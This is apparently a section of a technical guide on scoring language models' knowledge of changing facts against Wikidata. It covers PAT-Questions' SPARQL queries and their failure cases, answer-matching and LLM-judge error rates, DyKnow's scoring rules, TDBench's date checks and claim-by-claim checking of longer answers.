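Meem and colleagues used the full form for PAT-Questions, so it is a good test of how useful the dates are. They started from an older dataset, TempReason, whose questions name a year or an earlier holder. They replaced the year with "currently" and the earlier holder with phrases such as "the current team". TempReason also supplied the Wikidata identifiers.

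The 2,882 single-hop questions, which each require one fact, use nine properties: sports team (P54), position held (P39), employer (P108), political party (P102), head coach (P286), chairperson (P488), head of government (P6), head of state (P35) and owner (P127). Each property has a "current" and a "previous" template. The other 3,290 questions are multi-hop, meaning they join two facts.

Every question has an answer for December 2021 and one for December 2023. For the 2021 answers, the researchers describe a filter that keeps facts with an end date no later than December 2021. Taken literally, that filter would discard a prime minister who took office in 2020 and left in 2023, even though she was in office in December 2021. They may have described it loosely. The filter should keep whoever held the post on the chosen date, which is how Elbadry and colleagues define ground truth.

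The team checked 1,000 randomly chosen questions by hand but did not publish an error rate. They also removed questions for which the query found no answer, so every entry in the initial benchmark was complete enough to query. They promised to rerun the queries every quarter, reasoning that most of the facts change at most once every six months. A value that changes the day after a refresh would stay out of date in the published file for about three months.

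The published scores are for systems from 2023 or earlier, so they are very weak evidence of how models perform in late 2026. GPT-3.5 was the best of the five general models, answering 11.7% of the single-hop questions correctly from memory when marked against the December 2023 answers. The four open models scored between 2.0% and 8.4%. Web search raised GPT-3.5's score to 15.5% on single-hop questions but lowered it from 9.3% to 7.6% on multi-hop ones. The search itself caused much of the trouble, since its top five passages had a recall of only 19% for single-hop questions. On 50 multi-hop questions, Microsoft's New Bing got nine right and GPT-4 with web access got six.

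### The PAT-Questions queries line by line

In the query for a current value, a script replaces `SUB` with the item's identifier and `PROPERTY` with the property's:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `SELECT ?item ?itemLabel WHERE {` | Sets the output: the value's identifier and its name |
| `wd:SUB p:PROPERTY ?s .` | Finds each statement, `?s`, that the item has for this property |
| `?s ps:PROPERTY ?item .` | Reads the value of the statement |
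| `?s pq:P580 ?starttime .` | Reads the start time and discards statements that lack one |
| `FILTER NOT EXISTS{ ?s pq:P582 ?endtime .}` | Discards statements that have an end time |
| `SERVICE wikibase:label { … }` | Adds the name, in English if the query comes from a script |
| `order by desc(?starttime)` | Puts the latest start time at the top |

If a value has no English name, the label service returns its Q number, which no model is likely to give as an answer.

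Some people in office already have an end time because their term or contract is fixed. For them, Meem and colleagues use another query, which differs in two lines. It requires an end time and applies `FILTER(?endtime>NOW())` to keep only statements that end in the future. Both queries sort by start time, which implies that the top row is the answer, but neither discards the other rows.

The query for a previous value requires a start time and an end time, and uses `FILTER(?endtime <=NOW())` to keep only values that have already ended. It sorts the results by end time, and the instruction below it is to pick the value or values that ended most recently. None of these queries has a line for rank.

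The multi-hop questions need more care because most of their queries start from the stored answer to the first part of the question. For example, the record for the spouse of Indonesia's head of state stores Joko Widodo as the intermediate answer and Iriana as the final one. Widodo left office in October 2024, but rerunning only the query on his item will still return Iriana. The evaluator has to find the new president before looking up the spouse.

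As printed, the multi-hop queries would also fail on some of the benchmark's questions. They require a start time on the final fact, but several questions ask for a birthplace, which editors don't give a start time. The researchers mention special clauses in their script for cases the queries can't handle, and these may cover birthplaces. The printed query for "previous" questions also looks for a former value of the final fact, so if a question asks who now coaches a player's old club, the query returns a former coach.

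### One company, five variations

An invented company shows where each kind of query goes wrong. Its item has three statements for chief executive officer (P169). A led the company from 2015 to 2021. B took over in 2021 and C replaced B in 2025, but nobody has added an end time to B's statement. An evaluator runs the queries on 1 December 2026, when the correct answer is C.

In the variations below, statements have normal rank unless otherwise noted. D is a successor the company has already announced. X is someone an editor entered by mistake, with a start time in 2026 and no end time. Another editor later deprecated that statement.

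| Variation | Short form | PAT-Questions, current (top row first) | PAT-Questions, previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has preferred rank | C | C, B | A |
| No statement has preferred rank | A, B, C | C, B | A |
| C has no start time | A, B, C | B | A |
| D has a start time of 1 March 2027 | A, B, C, D | D, C, B | A |
| X is deprecated | A, B, C | X, C, B | A |

The short form is right only when an editor has given C preferred rank. Otherwise it returns everyone with normal rank, including A, who left in 2021. If the evaluator accepts any value that the query returns, outdated answers count as correct. For example, if 20 of 200 companies have no preferred statement and a model names a former chief executive for each of them, those answers add 10 percentage points to its score.

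The PAT-Questions query works well without preferred rank because it relies on dates. It returns C at the top in the first two rows of the table. But a missing start time removes C and leaves B as the only answer, without warning. This is the most harmful of the five results because a single clean row looks trustworthy.

D ranks first because the query never checks whether the start time has passed. If 12 of the 200 companies have announced a successor in this way, a model that names the right person every time scores 188 out of 200, or 94%. Adding an end time of 28 February 2027 to C's statement doesn't help, because the query for open-ended statements then returns D and B, while C appears only in the query for future end times. X ranks first because the full form matches deprecated statements and this query doesn't filter them out.

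The query for the previous value returns A every time, although B was the last to leave, because it selects the most recent end time and B has none. A forgotten end time therefore has little effect on the answer to a question about the current chief executive, but it makes the answer about the previous one wrong.

### Retrieving a whole history

A researcher who fetches the complete list of holders can check whether each entry is consistent with the next. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) did this to get pairs of old and new office holders. The paper studies models that give an outdated answer even though they can produce the newer one when the question includes a date.

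They used five properties that normally have one holder at a time: head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. For each, they retrieved every statement with its start time, end time and rank. They excluded deprecated statements but kept preferred and normal ones, which matters because former holders usually have normal rank. They then sorted each item's holders by start time and paired each holder with the next, so an item with $k$ holders gives at most $k-1$ pairs.

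A pair may be a replacement, in which one person succeeds another, or an addition, in which a second person joins the first. Hossain and colleagues separate the two mainly by testing whether the old term ends at about the time the new one begins:

$$|t_{\text{end}}^{\text{old}} - t_{\text{start}}^{\text{new}}| \le 60 \text{ days}$$

The 60-day margin allows for imprecise dates. A longer gap suggests a vacancy or a holder missing from Wikidata, and a longer overlap suggests that two people held the post together. The old holder must also have served at least 180 days, so that text naming them had time to accumulate. The two holders must be different people with English names in Wikidata, and the change must have happened between 2010 and 2024.

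Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande pass as consecutive heads of state of France because Sarkozy's term ends on 15 May 2012 and Hollande's starts the same day. Stephen Harper fails because his three terms as Canada's prime minister appear as separate statements, which makes him his own successor. A chief executive with an end time but no start time also fails. The GNOME Foundation, a software organisation, fails too because Wikidata listed two current chief executives for it, a real example of the problem with B and C.

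The rules left 8,746 pairs. About 3,600 concern heads of government, and chairpersons and head coaches account for about 2,400 each. There are only 208 for chief executives and 183 for heads of state. The researchers call the pairs verified, meaning only that every pair passes the automatic checks. They have drawn a sample of 200 for people to examine but have not yet reported the results, so the error rate is unknown.

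For the invented company, the change from A to B passes these rules if the dates fit. The change from B to C fails because B has no end time and because 2025 is outside the permitted years. Such caution is sensible in a study of past changes, where losing a pair does little harm. It is a bigger problem in a test of current knowledge, because the newest change is the one that matters and the one editors are most likely to have recorded only partly.

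The pairs also need filtering before they can serve as current reference answers. The study phrases its basic question in the present tense, such as who the head of state of France is, and compares how strongly a model favours each name in the pair. For Sarkozy and Hollande, both names are outdated, since Emmanuel Macron took office in 2017. An evaluator who uses the method to test current knowledge should keep only the last holder in each history.

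### A query that handles all five variations

A safer query keeps every statement that could be true today and leaves the final choice to an explicit rule. For a date $t$, it collects the set

$$K(t) = \{\, j : \text{rank}_j \ne \text{deprecated},\ \text{start}_j \le t \text{ or missing},\ \text{end}_j > t \text{ or missing} \,\}$$

where $j$ stands for one statement. In SPARQL, with the company's identifier in place of `COMPANY`, this becomes:

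```sparql
SELECT ?holder ?start ?end ?rank WHERE {
  wd:COMPANY p:P169 ?entry .
  ?entry ps:P169 ?holder .
  ?entry wikibase:rank ?rank .
  FILTER(?rank != wikibase:DeprecatedRank)
  OPTIONAL { ?entry pq:P580 ?start . }
  OPTIONAL { ?entry pq:P582 ?end . }
  FILTER(!BOUND(?start) || ?start <= NOW())
  FILTER(!BOUND(?end) || ?end > NOW())
}
ORDER BY DESC(?start)
```

`!BOUND(?start)` means that the statement has no start time, and `||` means "or". The query leaves out the label service, so the evaluator has to fetch names separately.

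The evaluator takes the holder with the latest start time if every row has a start time and no row other than the latest one has preferred rank. Otherwise, the evaluator sends the question to a person for checking or drops it from the test.

In all five variations the query returns only B and C, because A's term has ended, D's hasn't begun and X is deprecated. The rule then picks C in four of them. In the fifth, C has no start time, so the rule sets the question aside, which is better than marking models against B. The person who checks the question may find help in the item itself, such as a "replaces" qualifier (P1365) naming B on C's statement.

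The condition about preferred rank covers a case missing from the table. If an editor gave B preferred rank in 2021 and nobody moved that rank to C when C arrived, the short form returns only B. The dates and rank then conflict, and neither should be trusted automatically.

Evaluators should report how many questions they exclude. The excluded items are the badly maintained ones, and they may well concern less famous companies, which models also answer questions about less accurately. If 15 of 200 questions are excluded and a model answers 148 of the remaining 185 correctly, its score is 80%. If it had answered only five of the 15 excluded questions correctly, its score on all 200 would have been 76.5%.

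Imprecise dates can also make the query return the wrong result. An editor who knows only that someone left in 2026 enters the year, and the query service treats it as 1 January. A query run in June would then wrongly exclude someone who left in November. The full form can retrieve the precision of each date, so a script can flag any start or end date that gives only the current year.

No query can show whether B has left. If the company had appointed C as a joint chief executive in 2025, its item could contain the same three statements, with the same dates and ranks. B would then be a correct answer, but the rule would mark it wrong. The evaluator has to check a source outside Wikidata, such as the company's list of directors.

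## Marking a short answer

After a query returns Al Nassr as Ronaldo's club, the evaluator still has to decide whether the model's answer names the same club. It can mark a right answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong answer right (a false acceptance). These errors can change a score by tens of points even when every value in Wikidata is correct.

### Four ways to compare an answer with a value

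Exact match compares the two strings, usually after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. It rejects "Man United" when the label is "Manchester United F.C." It seldom accepts a wrong answer, because that happens only when two things share a name, such as a father and son who have both run the family firm. A looser version, containment, accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. This helps with full sentences, but it also accepts "He left Al Nassr for Benfica" when the reference answer is "Al Nassr".

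Adding Wikidata's aliases to the list of acceptable strings allows "Man United" to be marked correct. Elbadry and colleagues also convert all text to one Unicode form, so that accented letters match however they were encoded, and they check their matching program with 73 test cases. Matching still rejects a correct answer if the model uses a spelling that no editor has entered, and it accepts an answer meant for the wrong person if two people share an alias, as two presidents share "George Bush".

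Matching by identifier avoids comparing spellings. The evaluator finds the Wikidata item that the model's answer refers to and checks whether its Q number is the one the query returned. The evaluator has to do this linking rather than ask the model for the Q number, since models may invent identifiers. In a preliminary experiment for *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025), fewer than 1% of GPT-3.5's identifiers were right, though newer models may do better.

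Linking can also introduce errors. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a simple procedure for linking names in questions, in which GPT-5 mini writes out the full name and a program takes the first result from Wikidata's search. If this procedure were used on answers, the first result for "Everton" could be the Chilean club when the model meant the English one, and a correct answer would be rejected. A model that wrongly names Al-Nasr of Dubai could be marked correct if the search returns Al Nassr of Riyadh, the right answer.

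*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) reports that over 95% of a model's facts matched Wikidata once linking had succeeded, and that most failures came from choosing the wrong item among those with similar names. In *MAKIEval* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, 26% to 36% of the names in models' answers had no identifier, depending on the topic. Many of these were books, songs or dishes the models had made up. A missing identifier may therefore mean that linking failed or that the model invented the name, and someone has to check a sample to find out which.

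The last method is to have a language model mark the tested model's answer, given the question and the reference answer. This judge can recognise paraphrases that no alias list contains, but it may rely on what it learned in training instead of the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows a judge rejecting "Lando Norris" when the reference answer was Lando Norris. A judge can also wrongly accept an outdated name if it learned the same one as the model it is marking.

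### How often each method is wrong

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured these errors against facts that people had looked up. It used answers from five older systems, including ChatGPT and New Bing, to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Two annotators labelled 400 answers without seeing the reference answers, and 384 of the 400 were clearly correct or incorrect.

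If a model's true accuracy is $a$, the false rejection rate is $r$ and the false acceptance rate is $f$, its expected score is

$$\text{score} = a(1 - r) + (1 - a)f$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Method | False acceptances | False rejections | Score when true accuracy is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | 13% |
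| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% | 52% |
| BEM, a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 39.5% | 15.3% | 71% |
| Language model as judge, with the reference only | 2.7% | 19.8% | 57% |
| FactForm, the researchers' own method | 7.3% | 8.2% | 66% |

Exact match probably does so badly here because many of the answers were full sentences. In the researchers' pilot study, it missed 42% of the correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. BEM's score looks excellent only because the wrong answers it accepts and the correct answers it rejects cancel out. For a model that is right 30% of the time, BEM would give a score of 53%.

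The judge's 19.8% is partly due to old and incomplete reference answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked incorrect were factually correct. Using a current Wikidata value and its aliases as the reference should reduce this problem. FactForm avoids it by accepting any answer that matches the reference and checking the rest against Wikipedia, but this makes it less suitable for measuring agreement with Wikidata. It also did worse than the plain judge on answers the dataset had marked correct.

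Other measurements also show that judges are usually too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with people on legal questions that had official answers. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, and the judge was stricter in nearly all the disagreements. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted 3% of those that people rejected. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested individual judges on riddles from many cultures and found that they rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the plainly correct ones.

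By contrast, errors in marking the strongest models' answers worked in those models' favour. Two judges both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of GPT-5.5's. Errors like these widen the best models' lead in a ranking.

Clear instructions seem to help. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave its judge separate rules for single-answer, multiple-answer and ambiguous questions, and a person agreed with the verdicts 98% to 100% of the time. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports 92% accuracy on short answers. These figures come from different questions and models, so an evaluator can't assume that either applies to a new test.

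### When the judge's knowledge is out of date

A judge can easily disagree with the reference about facts that change over time. If a country changed its president after the judge's training ended, Wikidata will have the new name when the judge has only learned the old one.

Lee and colleagues created such conflicts on purpose. They replaced reference answers with other names and asked thirteen judges to mark answers against the replacements, regardless of the truth. On questions from FreshQA, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the replacement was a random name of the same type, and from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was a plausible one. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with random names and 0.3 with plausible ones.

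The plausible replacements more closely resemble one president succeeding another, so the smaller losses are probably the relevant ones. Losses were also low for facts that change often, perhaps because the judges held weaker beliefs about them. Famous replacement names increased the losses. A more forceful instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on random names from 32.8 points to 21.5 but didn't eliminate it.

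*Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may make worse judges, because GPT-5.2's performance fell most steeply when a text contradicted its knowledge. That result comes from tasks other than judging, and Lee and colleagues got more reassuring results when they tested GPT-5 directly as a judge.

An evaluator can avoid most of this trouble by using a judge only where string matching fails. A program first compares each answer with the names and aliases of the current holder and all past holders, and labels any answer it matches unambiguously. The judge marks the rest, and a person checks a sample of its verdicts. In Feng and colleagues' development data, a judge given only the references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, so the person should spend more time checking rejections.

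### Less detail, more detail and several right answers

Wikidata gives Ronaldo's birthplace as Funchal. "Madeira" and "Portugal" are also correct, though each is less specific than the last. Exact match rejects both. A judge may accept either, or accept an answer on one run and reject it on the next. When Feng and colleagues ran four graders twice, verdicts such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the least repeatable. FactForm gives a coarser answer 0.85 of a mark if Wikipedia doesn't settle the matter.

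The easiest remedy is to ask for a city. "Madeira" then fails because it isn't a city, and a judge that accepts it has made a false acceptance. If the question doesn't fix the level of detail, the evaluator can follow Wikidata's links from a place to the larger areas that contain it, and accept any place on that chain within an agreed limit. Companies have similar chains of owners. A mismatch there needs a closer look, since the model's answer may be more current than Wikidata's. According to *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (2023), models correctly named Exor as Ferrari's parent while Wikidata had an outdated value.

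Some properties have several correct values at once, as with Ronaldo's club and national team. An evaluator that accepts any current value will wrongly accept "Portugal" as the answer to a question about his club. But if it keeps only one value, it will wrongly reject an answer that names the other of two joint chief executives.

If the answer should be a single name, the evaluator should filter the values by type and accept any that remain. It should also reject an answer if the model gives a conflicting one alongside it, as the judge in *Why Don't You Know?* does. Otherwise a model could write "Juventus or Al Nassr" and be marked correct if either club was accepted.

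An answer to a question that asks for a whole list needs two scores, precision and recall. Suppose a board has eight members and a model names five people, four of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its names that are right, is 4/5 or 80%. Its recall, the share of the board that it named, is 4/8 or 50%. A single mark for including a correct name would not show that the model missed four members.

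### DyKnow: 130 facts and 24 models

*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) uses questions with one expected name. Its initial subjects were the 50 largest economies, 30 leading athletes and 25 organisations, chosen because prominent subjects are likely to appear in models' training data. Removing those for which Wikidata lacked the property or value left 130 facts: 78 about countries' heads of state and government, 28 about athletes' teams and 24 about organisations' leaders.

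GPT-4 rephrased the question for each kind of fact, three researchers reviewed the results, and the team kept three prompts per fact. The prompts were all in the present tense and didn't name a year. Chat models also received the instruction "Answer with the name only". The 24 models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Llama-3 and Apple's OpenELM, released in 2024.

For each fact, the researchers retrieved the current value and all earlier ones with their dates. An answer is correct if it gives the most recent value, outdated if it gives an earlier one, and irrelevant if it gives anything else. "Irrelevant" is an odd word for some of these, because it covers both invented names and real people who never held the post.

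Elbadry and colleagues use each model's training cutoff to divide outdated answers further. Llama-2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor in 2024. Wolf was still in office at the cutoff, so the training data could hardly have shown that he had been replaced. The model also named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left the club well before the cutoff. DyKnow labels both answers outdated, but only the one about Tuchel suggests that the model failed to learn or recall information available before its cutoff.

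Mousavi and colleagues retrieved the values on 18 December 2023, but some of the models came out in 2024. This is strange for a test designed to use values from the day of the evaluation. A model that correctly named somebody appointed in January 2024 would have been labeled "irrelevant". The effect was probably small, because training data usually ends months before a release.

The researchers also tried to update four of the models. One method, MEMIT, changes a model's parameters. It scored 83% on GPT-J's outdated facts but 33% on GPT-2's. Another, IKE, puts the new fact in the prompt. It scored 97% on GPT-J but 18% on Llama-2's chat version.

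### Best of three prompts or the average

DyKnow has two scoring rules. Under the best-of-three rule, a fact counts as correct if any of the three prompts produces the current value. If none does, the fact counts as outdated if at least one prompt produces an earlier value, and as irrelevant otherwise. The other rule averages the results of the three prompts. Each cell below gives the shares of correct, outdated and irrelevant answers. The last column shows how often a model gave the same answer to all three prompts.

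| Model | Best of three | Average | Same answer to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26 / 42 / 32% | 15 / 24 / 61% | 11% |
| Llama-3 | 57 / 36 / 7% | 37 / 34 / 29% | 25% |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 76 / 14 / 10% | 69 / 17 / 14% | 84% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57 / 35 / 8% | 56 / 35 / 9% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 80 / 13 / 7% | 77 / 15 / 8% | 94% |

By the best of three, Llama-3 and ChatGPT tie at 57%. By the average, ChatGPT leads by 19 points. The reason is consistency. If $c_i$ is the number of prompts, from 0 to 3, on which a model gets fact $i$ right, the two scores are

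$$\text{best} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge 1] \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{3}$$

Dividing the average by the best and multiplying by three gives the typical number of prompts, out of three, that succeed on facts the model got right at least once. This is $3 \times 37/57$, or 1.9, for Llama-3 and $3 \times 77/80$, or 2.9, for GPT-4. GPT-4 nearly always repeats a right answer when the wording changes, so extra attempts add little.

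A stricter rule would count a fact as correct only if the model gave the right answer on all three prompts. DyKnow doesn't report that score, but the published figures imply that it is at most about 27% for Llama-3 and at least about 71% for GPT-4. The gap between the two models is therefore 23 points when the best of the three answers counts, 40 when the three are averaged, and at least 44 under the strict rule.

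The right rule depends on the purpose. The average roughly reflects what somebody gets from asking a chatbot once. The best of three is better for finding out whether the model has the fact at all, though it also rewards a model for guessing differently each time. Part of Llama-3's inconsistency may come from the setup, since base models such as this one continue a text and did not get the instruction to answer with only a name.

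The OLMo 7B row in the published results looks wrong. The model gets 35% correct under both rules, which would mean that it never got a fact right on only one or two of the three prompts, yet it gave the same answer to all three for just 23% of facts. Its outdated and irrelevant figures are also swapped between the two rules.

### Estimating the age of training data

Mousavi and colleagues also used the dates on the values to estimate when a model's training text was written. Suppose a model's answer is that Ronaldo plays for Juventus, where Wikidata lists him from 2018 to 2021. That answer must come from text written around 2018 or later. Collecting the periods for all the model's correct and outdated answers gives a spread of years for its training text.

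The latest years in ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers were consistent with the cutoffs OpenAI had disclosed. ChatGPT's answers reached 2021 (cutoff September 2021), and GPT-4's included values from 2022 and 2023 (cutoff April 2023). OpenELM 1.1B's answers ranged from 2006 to 2020 and clustered between 2012 and 2016, which the researchers took as a sign of older training data.

The newest values in a model's answers are better evidence of how recent its training text is than the middle of the spread. A model may give an old answer even if it was trained on newer text, because old names appear in more documents. In the four open models that Hossain and colleagues tested, adding a date to the question resolved 61% to 81% of the cases where a model knew the new office holder but favoured the old one. These cases made up 4% to 10% of the changes that the models could recall.

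With 130 facts, few values change in any given month, so the estimate of a model's training cutoff can't be much more precise than a year. One new name could also be a lucky guess, so an evaluator should look for several. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test made to locate training cutoffs, found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training, and that models' own statements about their cutoffs were unreliable.

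### What newer models score

DyKnow's models are history now. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested much more recent ones on fast-changing questions from FreshQA, with and without web search:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 75.5% |
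| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.9% | 71.4% |

FreshQA questions often join several facts, while DyKnow asks for one fact about a famous subject, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5.4 knows less than GPT-4, which scored 80% on DyKnow. The percentages imply that there were only 49 FreshQA questions, so each is worth about two points and small differences mean nothing. The table does show that search helps a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 was 26 points behind GPT-5.4 from memory and only six behind with search.

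Across all three of the study's question sets, which include much harder questions, GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% from memory and 70.1% with search. When the two best systems failed, it was mainly because they had found the pages they needed but followed another page that conflicted with them, so better search alone won't make these systems reliable.

Outdated reference answers affected this test too. Hu and colleagues checked the questions by hand and found that 76% of the annotation errors were answers that had since changed.

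A system that can search also has to identify when it needs to. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), a version of GPT that could choose whether to search answered every simple factual question correctly without searching. On trending topics, it covered 51% of the expected content, compared with 72% for a version that almost always searched.

### Marking the dates as well

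A model can name the right person but give the wrong date for when that person took office. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* presents TDBench, a benchmark that marks both the name and the date. Its general questions come from Wikipedia, and others come from databases on subjects such as carbon taxes and same-sex marriage laws. The method would work equally well with Wikidata's start and end times.

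TDBench begins with facts that have only one value at a time, such as the holder of a given office in a given country. A program writes a database query for each fact, adding a condition such as "currently" or "ended before September 2000". GPT-4o turns the query into a question, and running the query supplies the answer. Of 130 questions checked, 91.5% matched their queries. The most common mistake was to turn "prime minister of Japan" into "Japanese prime minister", which replaces the office with a nationality.

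The query also determines which dates the model has to state. A question about a current post needs a start date, and a question about a completed term may need an end date too. If $f(q)$ is the set of dates needed for question $q$, the time accuracy is

$$T(q) = \frac{|\{t \in f(q) : t \text{ appears in the answer}\}|}{|f(q)|}$$

A model that gives one of two required dates gets 50%. If the question is who is King of the Netherlands, "Willem-Alexander, since April 2013" has the right name and date. "Willem-Alexander, since 2015" would get the mark for the name but none for the date. The strictest score requires the name and every date to be right.

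On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, eight models named the right value 56.9% of the time on average. When the date also had to be right, the average fell to 35.2%. Gemma2-27B fell from 69.3% to 32.8%, while Llama3.1-70B fell only from 64.6% to 56.7% and moved from third place to first.

Some of the drop comes from the marking. A language model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, checked the dates because the same day can be written in different ways, such as "26 Jan 2025" and "2025/01/26". It was right in 91.1% of the cases that people reviewed. Its errors included failing to match "April 1993" with 28 April 1993 and checking an end date when the question needed only a start date. Even if all its errors had been correct answers marked wrong, they would probably explain less than half of the 21.7-point drop.

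An evaluator who takes dates from Wikidata has to check whether a person served several terms, as Stephen Harper did. The answer that he became Canada's prime minister in 2006 is correct, but an evaluator who compared it with the start time of his last term would mark it wrong.

TDBench also added dates to DyKnow and compared the labels with those of human annotators, using 1,000 answers from eight models. The annotators judged 67% of the answers that DyKnow's original method labelled correct to be correct, and 98% when the method also checked dates. They apparently required the date to be right as well as the name, so a test that marks only names was bound to do badly by their standard. The 67% is close to the share of right names that came with right dates in TDBench's own results.

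If a user asks only who the king is, a wrong date in the explanation does not make the name wrong. But the date can show an evaluator that a model got the current name right by luck, as when it places Ronaldo at Manchester United in late 2021 but says he has been there since 2003. Evaluators should therefore record the scores for the name and the date in separate columns.

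## Checking claims in longer answers

With a short answer, the evaluator knows in advance which item and property the answer concerns. A paragraph makes several claims, and the evaluator has to work out the item and property for each from the text. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that older programs for checking facts against a knowledge graph often assume a single fact whose entities are already in the graph, so they can't be applied directly to free text.

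### A biography in three sentences

Suppose a model writes in June 2026: "Cristiano Ronaldo was born in Funchal. He joined Real Madrid in 2009 and now plays for Juventus. He is admired for his discipline in training."

The evaluator first splits the text into single claims, usually with a language model. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had a model write encyclopedia articles and then checked them. Their splitting prompt asks for one relationship per claim and the subject's name in each, so the second sentence becomes two claims and "He" becomes "Cristiano Ronaldo". The prompt doesn't mention dates, so an evaluator of time-sensitive facts should add an instruction to keep them. If "now" gets lost, "plays for Juventus" can turn into "has played for Juventus", which is true. The prompt also skips opinions, so it would drop the last sentence. Evaluators should keep such sentences to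 show how much of the text the check leaves out.

The evaluator next links each name to an item. The full name makes this easy here, but "Ronaldo" alone could lead to the Brazilian striker, who also played for Real Madrid. The evaluator then maps each phrase to a property. "Was born in" maps to place of birth (P19). "Joined" and "plays for" both map to P54, although "joined" concerns the start time and "plays for" the current value. No property matches "is admired for his discipline".

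The evaluator also needs the date that each claim refers to. The text gives 2009 for the move to Madrid, and "now" means the day on which the model wrote. After that, the values can be looked up:

| Claim | Property | Date | Value in Wikidata | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronaldo was born in Funchal | P19 | Not needed | Funchal | Supported |
| Ronaldo joined Real Madrid in 2009 | P54 | 2009 | Real Madrid, from 2009 | Supported |
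| Ronaldo plays for Juventus | P54 | June 2026 | Al Nassr | Contradicted |
| Ronaldo is admired for his discipline in training | None | None | None | Not covered |

For a claim that item $s$ has value $v$ for property $p$ at time $t$, let $V(t)$ be the set of values that Wikidata gives for that time. The verdict is then:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{supported} & \text{if } v \in V(t) \\ \text{contradicted} & \text{if } v \notin V(t),\ V(t) \neq \emptyset \text{ and } p \text{ has one value at a time} \\ \text{not covered} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

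Requiring that a property have only one value at a time prevents false contradictions. If a text says that somebody speaks Italian and Wikidata lists only Portuguese and English, the list may be incomplete. But a footballer normally plays for one club at a time, so once the evaluator has filtered out national teams, a current Wikidata entry for Al Nassr contradicts a claim that the player is at Juventus.

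Wikidata has enough data to check three of the four claims, and two of those are correct. A separate question is whether a claim that Wikidata does not cover should ever count as false.

### How often each step goes wrong

Splitting an answer into claims is hard to score because a sentence can have several correct splits. *ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks text against Wikidata claim by claim. Its best model reproduced the exact wording of 1,031 of the 1,677 claims in the reference split, or 61%. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran a different splitter twice on the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers read 300 of the extracted claims and agreed that 24 weren't claims.

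*EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025) tested the next steps on a closely related task, in which a program reads a new Wikipedia passage and proposes the changes it implies for Wikidata. The benchmark pairs 376,000 passages with 1.25 million changes, based on ten snapshots from 2019 to 2025. One program, ReLiK, links everything it extracts to Wikidata's items and properties. It found only 12% to 17% of the expected statements, depending on the year and whether the statement was new to Wikidata.

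That figure understates how well extraction works. The researchers found that many of the extracted statements had the right meaning but weren't among the benchmark's expected statements. A checker has an easier job, since it only has to find the facts the text asserts, not guess which of them an editor chose to record. EMERGE also leaves out dates and numbers, so it can't measure how often a program assigns a claim to the wrong time.

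In *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions*, Alekseev, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) measured linking and property choice separately. Their system translates questions into SPARQL by linking the names, picking properties from a list of candidates and having a small language model write the query. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 100. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

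| Question set | Linking names | Choosing among ten properties | Product | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-10 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 38 | 31.0 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 57.4 | 65.8 | 38 | 31.2 |
| RuBQ 2.0 | 57.2 | 73.1 | 42 | 46.8 |
| PAT-Questions | 93.1 | 43.5 | 40 | 39.0 |

On PAT-Questions, the search included the right properties among the ten candidates essentially every time, but the model still chose badly. Wikidata's properties can be close in meaning, and their names don't always match ordinary usage. For example, the 2026 audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* removed test questions that credited a sculpture to the foundry that cast it instead of the sculptor.

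The system does worse on questions with unfamiliar phrasing. It scored 12.5 on PAT-Questions when trained only on the other three question sets, compared with 38.9 when trained on PAT-Questions itself. Free text varies more than any of these sets, so a checker may well do worse on it.

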